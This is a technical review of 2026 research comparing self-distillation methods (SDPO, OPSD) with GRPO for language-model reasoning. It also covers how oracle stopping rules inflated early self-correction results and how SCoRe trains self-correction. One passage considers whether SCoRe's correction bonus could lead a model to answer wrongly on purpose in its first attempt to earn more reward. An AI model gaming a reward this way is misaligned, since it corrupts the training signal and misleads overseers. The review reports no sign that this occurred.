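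$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid h_t, c)}{\pi_S(v \mid h_t)},$$

which is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same weight. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The teacher then disagrees with only a few tokens of the code.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% after training with SDPO and 41.2% after training with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was another successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

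The programming result doesn't show that the model got better at new problems. Hübotter and colleagues trained on every problem in the benchmark, with half of each problem's test cases removed, and then tested on the same problems. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* repeated the experiment with half of the problems held out. These are the changes in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs:

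| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gain carried over to unseen test cases for the training problems (18.4 points for Qwen3-8B). The students had therefore learned programs that worked, but only for problems they had practised. SDPO was ahead of GRPO on those problems after 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models.

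On science and tool use, SDPO improved accuracy on new questions from the area used for training. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across the five areas rose from 49.6% to 66.1%, close to the 67.0% it reached with GRPO. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other four areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point.

### Taking the solution away

In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the teacher sees the solution and uses thinking mode. A teacher without the solution can still change the student if its thinking mode differs from the student's. If the modes also match, the teacher and student start out identical, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing.

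*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* and Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, kept the thinking teacher and the non-thinking student, and varied what the teacher saw. Both tested on the three contests that Zhao and colleagues used:

| Study | Model size | Thinking at test | Before training | Own solution | No solution | Another problem's solution |
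| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* | 8 billion | On | 63.1% | 65.0% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 8 billion | On | 62.5% | 64.4% | 64.4% | – |
| *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* | 8 billion | Off | 19.3% | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 8 billion | Off | 19.3% | 49.9% | 50.5% | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 4 billion | Off | 18.9% | 46.4% | 34.6% | – |
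| Shrestha and Tessier | 1.7 billion | Off | 9.7% | 22.6% | 16.3% | – |

When tested with thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter model gained about two points regardless of what its teacher saw. Li and colleagues got a similar result. Their three model sizes averaged 53.5% on four contests before training, 56.2% after training with a teacher that saw the solution, and 55.4% after training with one that didn't.

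The gains are much larger with thinking off at test, apparently because the students had learned to reason at length in a mode that normally skips reasoning. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, students of thinking teachers wrote roughly three to six times as much as before, and up to 70% of their responses contained a stray marker that closes a thinking block. The effect also appears in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no setting for turning thinking on or off. It gained 3.6 points when it was its own teacher and 13.8 when the teacher was a separately trained thinking model from the same family.

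These gains have limited practical value. The 8-billion-parameter model already scores 63% with thinking on, and the non-thinking students no longer give short answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the training set's written reasoning also worked better, reaching 50.0% with thinking off.

A teacher that sees a wrong answer can help a model as much as one that sees the right answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that saw only a final answer. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the answers were correct, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. Olmo-3-7B-Think lost 4.6 to 6.6 points whether the answers were right or wrong.

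Still, the content of a solution seems to have a small effect. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares six versions of the privileged text for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, all ending in the same answer. The tests, run with thinking on, used 384 held-out problems, which give more precise estimates than 90 contest problems. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no reference, 2.4 with either the bare answer or the full trace, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The 1.3-point difference between the polished solution and no reference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

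With another model, SmolLM3-3B, giving the teacher full traces instead of no reference raised the student's score by 2.0 points at step 50, but by step 100 every student scored below the starting model. In two single-run comparisons with Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the privileged text with text of the same length from another problem lowered the score by about two points. So a relevant solution probably helps a little, but most of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement occurs without it.

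### An audit in four stages

A teacher with the solution is clearly better at solving the problem but, surprisingly, not much better at teaching. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) looks for where the advantage disappears by checking whether the teacher can use the solution, whether its probabilities then favour good reasoning, whether the student learns from them, and whether the student applies what it learned when working alone.

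**Using the solution.** They collected problems that each model had failed in all 12 attempts, and had the teacher try again. The second table column shows its success rate with only the problem:

| Model size | Problem only | Another problem's solution | Own solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

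Some of the improvement comes from copying. AI judges found that a third of the newly correct responses closely reproduced the solution, and that fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation. The solution also helped the teacher continue from a student's mistake, raising its success rate from such points by 22 to 26 percentage points.

But the teacher can recover from a mistake without noticing it, by following the solution from there. Qiu and Agarwal therefore showed it 200 pairs of partial attempts, one cut off before an error and one after it, and asked whether each was correct so far. With the solution, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Qiu and Agarwal counted some responses as wrong because they had no readable verdict, which lowers these figures somewhat.

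**Favouring good reasoning.** OPSD never asks the teacher for a verdict in words, so the teacher's token probabilities might still reflect the student's errors. If they did, the teacher should disagree more with wrong attempts than with right ones. In most settings, the size of the disagreement distinguished wrong attempts from right ones hardly better than chance. Qiu and Agarwal also had the student write four continuations from a point just before an error, then chose one either by the student's own probabilities or by how much the teacher's probabilities exceeded the student's. Using the teacher's probabilities led to a correct answer more often for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (63.1% vs. 57.4%), but made no clear difference for the larger models.

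When the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, students did better if their teacher saw only the problem than if it also saw the solution. On five contests, tested with thinking off, they scored 1.4 points higher for the smallest model, 15.2 for the middle one and 8.6 for the largest, though the 1.4-point difference could be chance. With thinking on, the differences were small and mixed. Qiu and Agarwal call the pattern "reasoning arbitrage" because the student gains from a mode the same model already has.

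They also trained the model on a few hard problems about 16 times each. Some of these were problems it had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off. After training, it solved those in only 3% to 7% of attempts with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with thinking on. Even with this much repetition, little of the model's ability with thinking on carried over to answering with thinking off.

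In the final test, students fine-tuned on verified corrections that the teacher had written from the point of an error became better at predicting such corrections, but no better at recovering from errors on their own. The test used only 20 to 25 held-out questions, and the models already answered about 90% of them correctly, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Does the update point towards higher reward?

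One argument for self-distillation is that a well-informed teacher should move the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning, only with less noise. This would be true of an ideal teacher that takes the student's distribution over whole attempts and makes the correct ones more likely:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_S(y \mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where *R* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, β sets how strongly the teacher favours correct attempts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since *R* is 0 or 1, the exponential equals 1 + (e<sup>1/β</sup> − 1)*R*. The constant 1 contributes nothing to the update, because the student's probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

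$$-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_S) = \frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{Z}\;\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}[R(y)],$$

so imitating this teacher increases expected reward as directly as possible.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* tested whether real teachers come close. The researchers computed each method's first update on training problems and measured its cosine similarity with the update that would most increase reward on held-out problems. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that a small enough step would lower the reward. For Qwen3 models on mathematics, GRPO with thinking off scored between 0.02 and 0.17, while all 24 versions of OPSD scored between −0.21 and −0.07. The OPSD updates were much less noisy than GRPO's, as expected, but they consistently pointed away from the direction that would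 increase held-out reward.

This is good evidence that the teacher isn't close to the ideal one, but the measure doesn't predict the result of training. With thinking off, OPSD with a thinking teacher scored about −0.16 for Qwen3-8B, yet it raised that model's accuracy from 19.3% to between 33% and 45%. The measurement applies to a tiny step from the starting weights, and after a full run the model can respond in a quite different style.

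### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most for the 4-billion-parameter model with a thinking teacher. Giving the teacher the solution raised the model's non-thinking score by 12 points in Shrestha and Tessier's experiments and lowered it by 15 in Qiu and Agarwal's. Training data may explain part of the difference, since Shrestha and Tessier used NuminaMath and Qiu and Agarwal used OpenThoughts. When Shrestha and Tessier trained on science problems instead, the solution no longer helped the 4-billion-parameter model, and it lowered the smallest model's scores on all three science tests.

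The result also depends on when training stops. In Qiu and Agarwal's runs, students of the solution-reading teacher were one to two points ahead at step 20 but had lost that lead by step 100. Qiu and Agarwal compared three runs at a fixed step, whereas Shrestha and Tessier ran each condition once and used two of the tests to choose each student's best checkpoint.

Limits on response length can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested their students with thinking off, and those trained without a reference beat those trained with full traces by 10.8 points. When the researchers graded only the first 4,000 or so tokens of each response, the students trained with full traces scored higher, because the others needed longer responses to reach their answers.

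Results with thinking off for both teacher and student are harder to reconcile. For 8-billion-parameter models, again averaged over the same three contests:

| Study | Before training | Own solution | Another problem's solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 19.3% | 48.8% | 58.6% |
| *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.1% |

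Shrestha and Tessier tested these students with a setting that discourages repeated tokens, but tested the starting model without it, so the students' gain over the starting model may not come entirely from training. The setting can't explain why another problem's solution worked better, since both groups of students were tested with it.

Their loss may also have worked differently. They set the cap τ to 0.0000001 for non-thinking teachers, compared with 0.06 for thinking teachers. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The first token contributes 0.53 to the forward KL and the second contributes −0.16. A tiny cap turns the first contribution into a constant, so the student can reduce its loss only by making the second token more likely, which takes it further from the teacher. Training with such a cap could reinforce the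 student's existing tendencies almost regardless of what the teacher saw. That would fit their finding that the students' uncertainty fell sharply during training, and by nearly the same amount with right and wrong solutions.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* reports a similarly puzzling drop in the student's average score, from 18.7% to 0.8%, when a 4-billion-parameter teacher saw only the problem and thinking was off for both models. Teacher and student had essentially the same information and weights, so there should have been almost nothing to learn. Such a large drop suggests that the training procedure was unstable, which makes it risky to credit the other students' gains to the worked solutions in their teachers' prompts.

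Whether the student thinks at length during training matters most. When Zhang and colleagues had students do so, with the same teacher and references, gains turned into losses for both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B. Qiu and Agarwal also found that students ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the starting model when both teacher and student had thinking on. But students trained with a modified version of OPSD, which discounts whatever the teacher favours only because it has seen the solution, ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model. These small gains are the clearest evidence that a solution can improve a student's reasoning, because a teacher without the solution can't teach anything in this setting.

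## Why do students of solution-reading teachers express less doubt and check less?

A model with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to write "wait" or try another approach, so it gives such words a low probability. When this model scores a student's attempt, training makes the student less likely to write them too, even though the student doesn't have the solution and may need to correct its mistakes. Students trained this way often get worse at hard mathematics, especially when they are allowed to reason at length. It is less clear how much of the decline comes from the missing words themselves.

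### How the solution changes the scores

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten markers of doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively". They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model with 7 billion parameters, solved in at most half of its attempts. The model then tried them again with different text in its prompt:

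| In the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Problem and a solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Problem and a response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Problem and the full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

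The last column divides the average number of markers by the average length. With the full solution, the model wrote far less and used doubt markers only a third as often for the same length of text. The write-up alone had little effect on length or doubt, though it raised accuracy a lot.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores of individual words. A student with 1.7 billion parameters wrote several attempts, and a teacher with 8 billion parameters scored them with and without privileged information. The scores are log-ratios, as in SDPO, so a negative score makes the student less likely to write the word again. The teacher supported words that introduce a second look, such as "wait" and "maybe", when it lacked the privileged information, but penalized them when it had it, even in an attempt that went on to reach the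 right answer. In that attempt, one "but" scored −12.7, which means the teacher gave it about 1/300,000 of the probability that the student did.

These are a few selected passages, but Kim and colleagues' averages also show that the student and teacher differ unusually strongly on expressions of doubt. The KL divergence between them was above average for every marker of doubt measured, from about twice the average for "Wait" to nearly seven times for one form of "Hmm".

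Doubt words often appear where the reasoning could continue in several ways. Kaur and colleagues call a position a fork if the most likely next token has a probability below 25%, and a lock if it has a probability above 65%. They measured both in the teacher's predictions on students' text. For a thinking model with 4 billion parameters, giving the teacher a full solution lowered the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the share of locks from 69% to 77%. The shares hardly changed for an instruction-tuned model of the same size, which responds without a long reasoning trace. The full-solution measurements covered only the first 1,536 tokens of each attempt, compared with 3,072 in the other conditions, so part of the thinking model's change could come from measuring an earlier part of its reasoning.

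### Fine-tuning on confident solutions

To see whether the confident style matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct responses. One version trained on responses written from the problem alone, and the other on responses written with the full solution in the prompt:

| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 (an easier contest) | MATH-500 |
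| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

All the training responses were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the fall. But the responses written with the solution averaged about 2,000 tokens and the others about 12,000, so this experiment can't separate the effect of less doubt from the effect of shorter reasoning.

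Training on confident responses can harm a model even if no teacher has seen a solution. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct responses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell for all five. The same 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 50.0% to 30.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter version from 80.0% to 43.3%.

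The size of the harm is uncertain, because each score comes from one attempt at each of 30 problems. Robert and Qader warn that AIME scores can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. The scores before training are the best of three sampling settings, and the larger model got only 50% with one of the other settings. If the fine-tuned models' scores weren't picked the same way, the comparison exaggerates the loss.

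### Training on the student's own attempts

Self-distillation has a similar effect when the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Kim and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO by training models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions cut it by about 40% in relative terms. The relative loss was 12% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. Showing the teacher only the write-up reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, but lowering it only delayed the decline.

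An AI judge found an average of 21.4 expressions of doubt per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. SDPO also made the student's predictions more certain, lowering their average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. These SDPO results come from a frozen teacher. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's made the responses even shorter and the loss larger, probably because a more confident student then becomes a more confident teacher.

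One contest problem shows how a missing check can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read downwards add up to 99. The model trained with GRPO worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8, which leaves 45 ways. The model trained with SDPO derived both facts but used only the first when counting, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked its result only against the example in the problem, which satisfies both conditions. Trying 000 above 999 would have exposed the mistake, because the numbers read downwards then add up to 27 instead of 99.

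Kaur and colleagues trained five thinking models with OPSD, with thinking on for both student and teacher. These are average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT:

| Model | Before training | After OPSD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

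The largest drop is 17% in relative terms. The training was repeated with two more random seeds, and all 15 students scored below the model they started from, though the difference for OLMo is small enough to be due to chance.

The best evidence that the solution is responsible comes from an experiment with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problems, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solutions. The two-point gain could be chance, but the gap of about four points between the two students is probably not. The student wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the teacher without solutions, and 2.54 times after learning from the teacher with them.

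### The effect of response length

All of Kaur and colleagues' students trained on attempts of at most 4,096 tokens but were tested with a limit of 38,912. Short training attempts alone can't explain the losses, because the student taught by a larger teacher that did not see solutions trained under the same limit and did not decline. The test limit also matters a lot. Models trained with OPSD did about as well as the original models or better with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but about as well or worse with 32,000 or more. The original models kept improving as the limit rose, while the students tended to stop earlier, after an average of 15,391 tokens instead of 19,395.

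A teacher that saw only the final answer produced smaller gains at short limits and smaller losses at long ones. When tested with thinking on, Qwen3-4B scored 53.2% after OPSD with thinking on and 59.0% after OPSD with thinking off.

So the same student can look better or worse than the original depending on the test. The shorter reasoning may be an improvement for a company that pays for every token and has fairly easy questions. But the students lose the most on hard problems that need a long attempt, which is where thinking models are most useful.

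### Where less doubt does no harm

In chemistry, SDPO makes responses much shorter while accuracy rises quickly. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* reports that SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions from 41.3% to 77.7%, while GRPO raised it to 68.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of questions. The 2,400 chemistry questions cover six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. A student that has practised a procedure hundreds of times can apply it without considering alternatives.

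They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. SDPO lowered accuracy on contest problems outside the training set, and lowered it more when the training set was smaller. Similarly, SDPO's gains in chemistry came with the losses in other areas described earlier.

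The training also seems to harm instruction-tuned models less, perhaps because they write fewer second thoughts to begin with. Kaur and colleagues trained two of them on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and accuracy on new puzzles rose from 84.1% to 86.5% for one and from 77.5% to 81.4% for the other. But when they averaged these scores with those from the three contests, each model gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and one of the two matching thinking models gained 1.6. The difference is clearer in a second comparison, where OPSD raised the contest average of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B from 44.0% to 48.0% and lowered the thinking version's average from 61.1% to 56.0%.

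### Are the words a cause or a sign?

If missing doubt words cause the drop in accuracy, removing them by other means should lower it too. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing GRPO so that every doubt marker received a weight of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. Kim and colleagues treat this as causal evidence, and it is the most direct available. However, the change also penalizes part of every successful attempt that contains a marker, which might lower accuracy whichever words were penalized. Penalizing equally common ordinary words would show whether the drop is specific to doubt words.

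Adding doubt can also help. In a study of strategic information allocation, Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts by two models that rarely question their own work, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the models continue. About 15% of the failures then ended in the right answer. Some would have done so without the phrase, because continuing from an early point is partly a fresh attempt. But when the attempts were cut off 90% of the way through, models without the phrase recovered almost none.

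Blocking words such as "wait" during a test lowered accuracy by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead and checked their work anyway, which suggests that the check matters more than the word. Most doubts are also unnecessary. When thinking models questioned an earlier step without a visible error, they were on a wrong path only 24% of the time. A student could lose many of its doubts without much harm, as long as it kept the ones that catch mistakes.

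Counts of doubt markers are a poor guide to accuracy. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, found that OPSD sharply reduced doubt markers in Qwen3-8B. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, though, "Wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 occurrences across the test responses while accuracy fell. The same model lost most of its expressions of doubt in Kim and colleagues' SDPO runs, and its accuracy fell there too, so the number of doubt words can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues think the extra "Wait"s are repetition without real reconsideration.

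Some of Kaur and colleagues' results also count against a simple causal explanation. Across their five models, words for backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and words for checking from 1.63 to 1.35, so much of the drop in doubt per response comes from shorter responses. The student of the larger teacher without solutions reached 38.5% when that teacher scored only doubt markers, and 38.6% when it scored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. A teacher that saw no solution but was told to be concise also produced gains at short limits and losses at long ones. Kaur and colleagues say that they have not established the cause.

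The best-supported explanation is that these teachers discourage long, exploratory reasoning in general, and that the loss of useful checks is part of the damage. Shen and colleagues' analysis of the scores fits this explanation. They compared the usual teacher with one that saw the solution but not the problem. Where the usual teacher's scores differed from the student's, they mostly shifted towards what the solution alone would predict, so the student was learning to follow a solution it would not have when used.

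Asking the teacher to sound less certain doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues told the solution-reading model to work from scratch and express as much uncertainty as it could. Doubt markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, far below the 182.5 the model produced without the solution. A student trained with this teacher did slightly better on the 2024 AIME than one whose teacher got the ordinary prompt, but it still lost much of its original accuracy.

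## Which self-correction results depended on knowing the right answer?

Several early demonstrations of self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer, relied on a program that compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions once they matched. Without that help, the answers of models from 2023 usually got worse when they revised their reasoning. Some newer models improve their answers unaided, especially after training that rewards successful corrections, but results still vary a lot by model and task.

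### A reward or a stopping rule

An oracle signal is information about whether an answer is actually right. Developers can use it as a reward in training, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and the results are sound as long as they don't use it to guide the model's revisions during testing. If they do use it to choose which answers the model revises, they inflate the score, because the model never gets a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

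Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on its first try. When it revises, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and makes 15% of its right answers wrong. If an oracle identifies the wrong answers and the model revises only those, it gains 20% of 40, or 8 points, and scores 68%. If the model revises everything, it also loses 15% of 60, or 9 points, and scores 59%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the first-try accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, revising everything changes accuracy by

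$$\Delta = (1-p)\,f - p\,s.$$

An oracle stop removes the second term, so even bad revisions can't lower the score. Without one, revision is riskier for an accurate model, which has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers, a model that starts at 60% accuracy breaks even when it spoils 13% of its right answers, but a model that starts at 90% breaks even at 2.2%. In one of Zhang's tests, on yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it had started at 89%.

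### The early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined two prompting methods, RCI and Reflexion, that had reported large gains. In both, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and tries again. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of this with and without an oracle stop:

| Model | Test | First answer | With oracle stop | Without oracle |
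| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 scores come from only 100 or 200 questions per test, but the pattern is the same in every row. On CommonsenseQA, even guessing would raise the score if an oracle stopped the model once it had the right answer. After a wrong first answer, a model that guesses twice among the four remaining options will find the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

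Some of the harm came from the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implies that the answer has problems. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that two yogurts a day, at four for $5, cost $75 over 30 days. After this instruction, it reported a mistake that wasn't there. More neutral instructions did less harm but didn't help. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0% with three different instructions.

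Huang and colleagues also found two problems that don't involve an oracle. One is comparing methods that use different numbers of responses. When both methods used nine responses on GSM8K, a debate between several copies of a model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent responses scored 88.2%. The other is a weak first prompt. The Self-Refine method had improved results on a task where the model must write text using every concept in a list, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Adding that request raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 81.8%, and revising afterwards lowered it to 75.1%.

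*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, came to a similar conclusion. After excluding studies that used oracles or weak first prompts, it found no major work in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models could correct their answers when given reliable feedback, but had trouble producing that feedback themselves. Fine-tuning models to self-correct also worked, though often with more than 100,000 examples.

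### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used the right answers only as a training reward. Their method is called SCoRe. In their tests, the model answered each problem and then got the same instruction every time, to correct any error there might be. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, with the last two columns as shares of all problems:

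| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
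| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A stopping rule that uses the right answer (an oracle stop) can hide a drop in accuracy. In the first row, the untrained model fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, but with an oracle stop it would have risen to 57.2%.

Fine-tuning on correction traces failed for two reasons. First, if every trace starts with a wrong answer, the model gets no training in keeping a right one, but adding right answers to the data made it leave almost every answer unchanged. Second, the traces contain the original model's mistakes. As fine-tuning on the paired answers went on, the model got better at fixing those mistakes but worse at fixing the ones it was now making, which is the usual weakness of off-policy training.

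Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own mistakes, but rewarding only the second attempt also failed to teach it to correct them. A model can earn the full reward by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can't get more reward by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to change its answer. In the second stage, both attempts get a reward, and the second also gets a bonus of α(*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>), where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the second attempt gets 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for replacing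 a right answer with a wrong one.

With the bonus, a repaired mistake earns a total reward of 3 over both attempts, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model might learn to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. Removing the bonus lowered second-attempt accuracy to 62.6%, and skipping the first training stage lowered it to 61.4%.

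Most of SCoRe's advantage over the untrained model comes from changing fewer correct answers to incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning on a single attempt is a stronger baseline, with a score of 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but required an extra response. The extra response seems to be a good use of computation. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote improved accuracy by 7.4 points when all responses were independent, and by 10.5 points when half were corrections of the other half. On HumanEval, a programming test, SCoRe's second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% without access to the test cases.

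Some research still uses oracle stops, which end revision once the model's answer is known to be correct. *DRIFT* (2026) describes SCoRe as giving the model negative feedback if its first answer is wrong, and compares it with other methods on that basis. Kumar and colleagues gave no such feedback in their own tests of SCoRe, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

### Teaching with the verdict or the solution

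In *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a model learns from its own attempts and from being told whether each one is right. The method, SD-Zero, starts with self-revision training. The model answers a question and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the researchers append "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." If it is right, they append a sentence about rephrasing the solution. The model then writes a second response. The researchers keep about 6,000 examples in which the second response is right.

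The model is fine-tuned on two tasks. In the first, it gets the first response and the verdict and writes the second response. In the second, it gets only the question and writes the whole sequence, including the verdict. The second task therefore trains the model to predict the privileged information, since it has to judge its own answer to write the correct verdict.

The next phase is OPSD with reverse KL. The teacher is a frozen copy of the revised model that sees the student's whole attempt and whether it was right. These are average scores on eight mathematics and programming tests:

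| Model | Before training | GRPO | Self-revision training | Full SD-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.8% | 53.1% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 41.1% | 44.8% | 50.3% | 51.5% |

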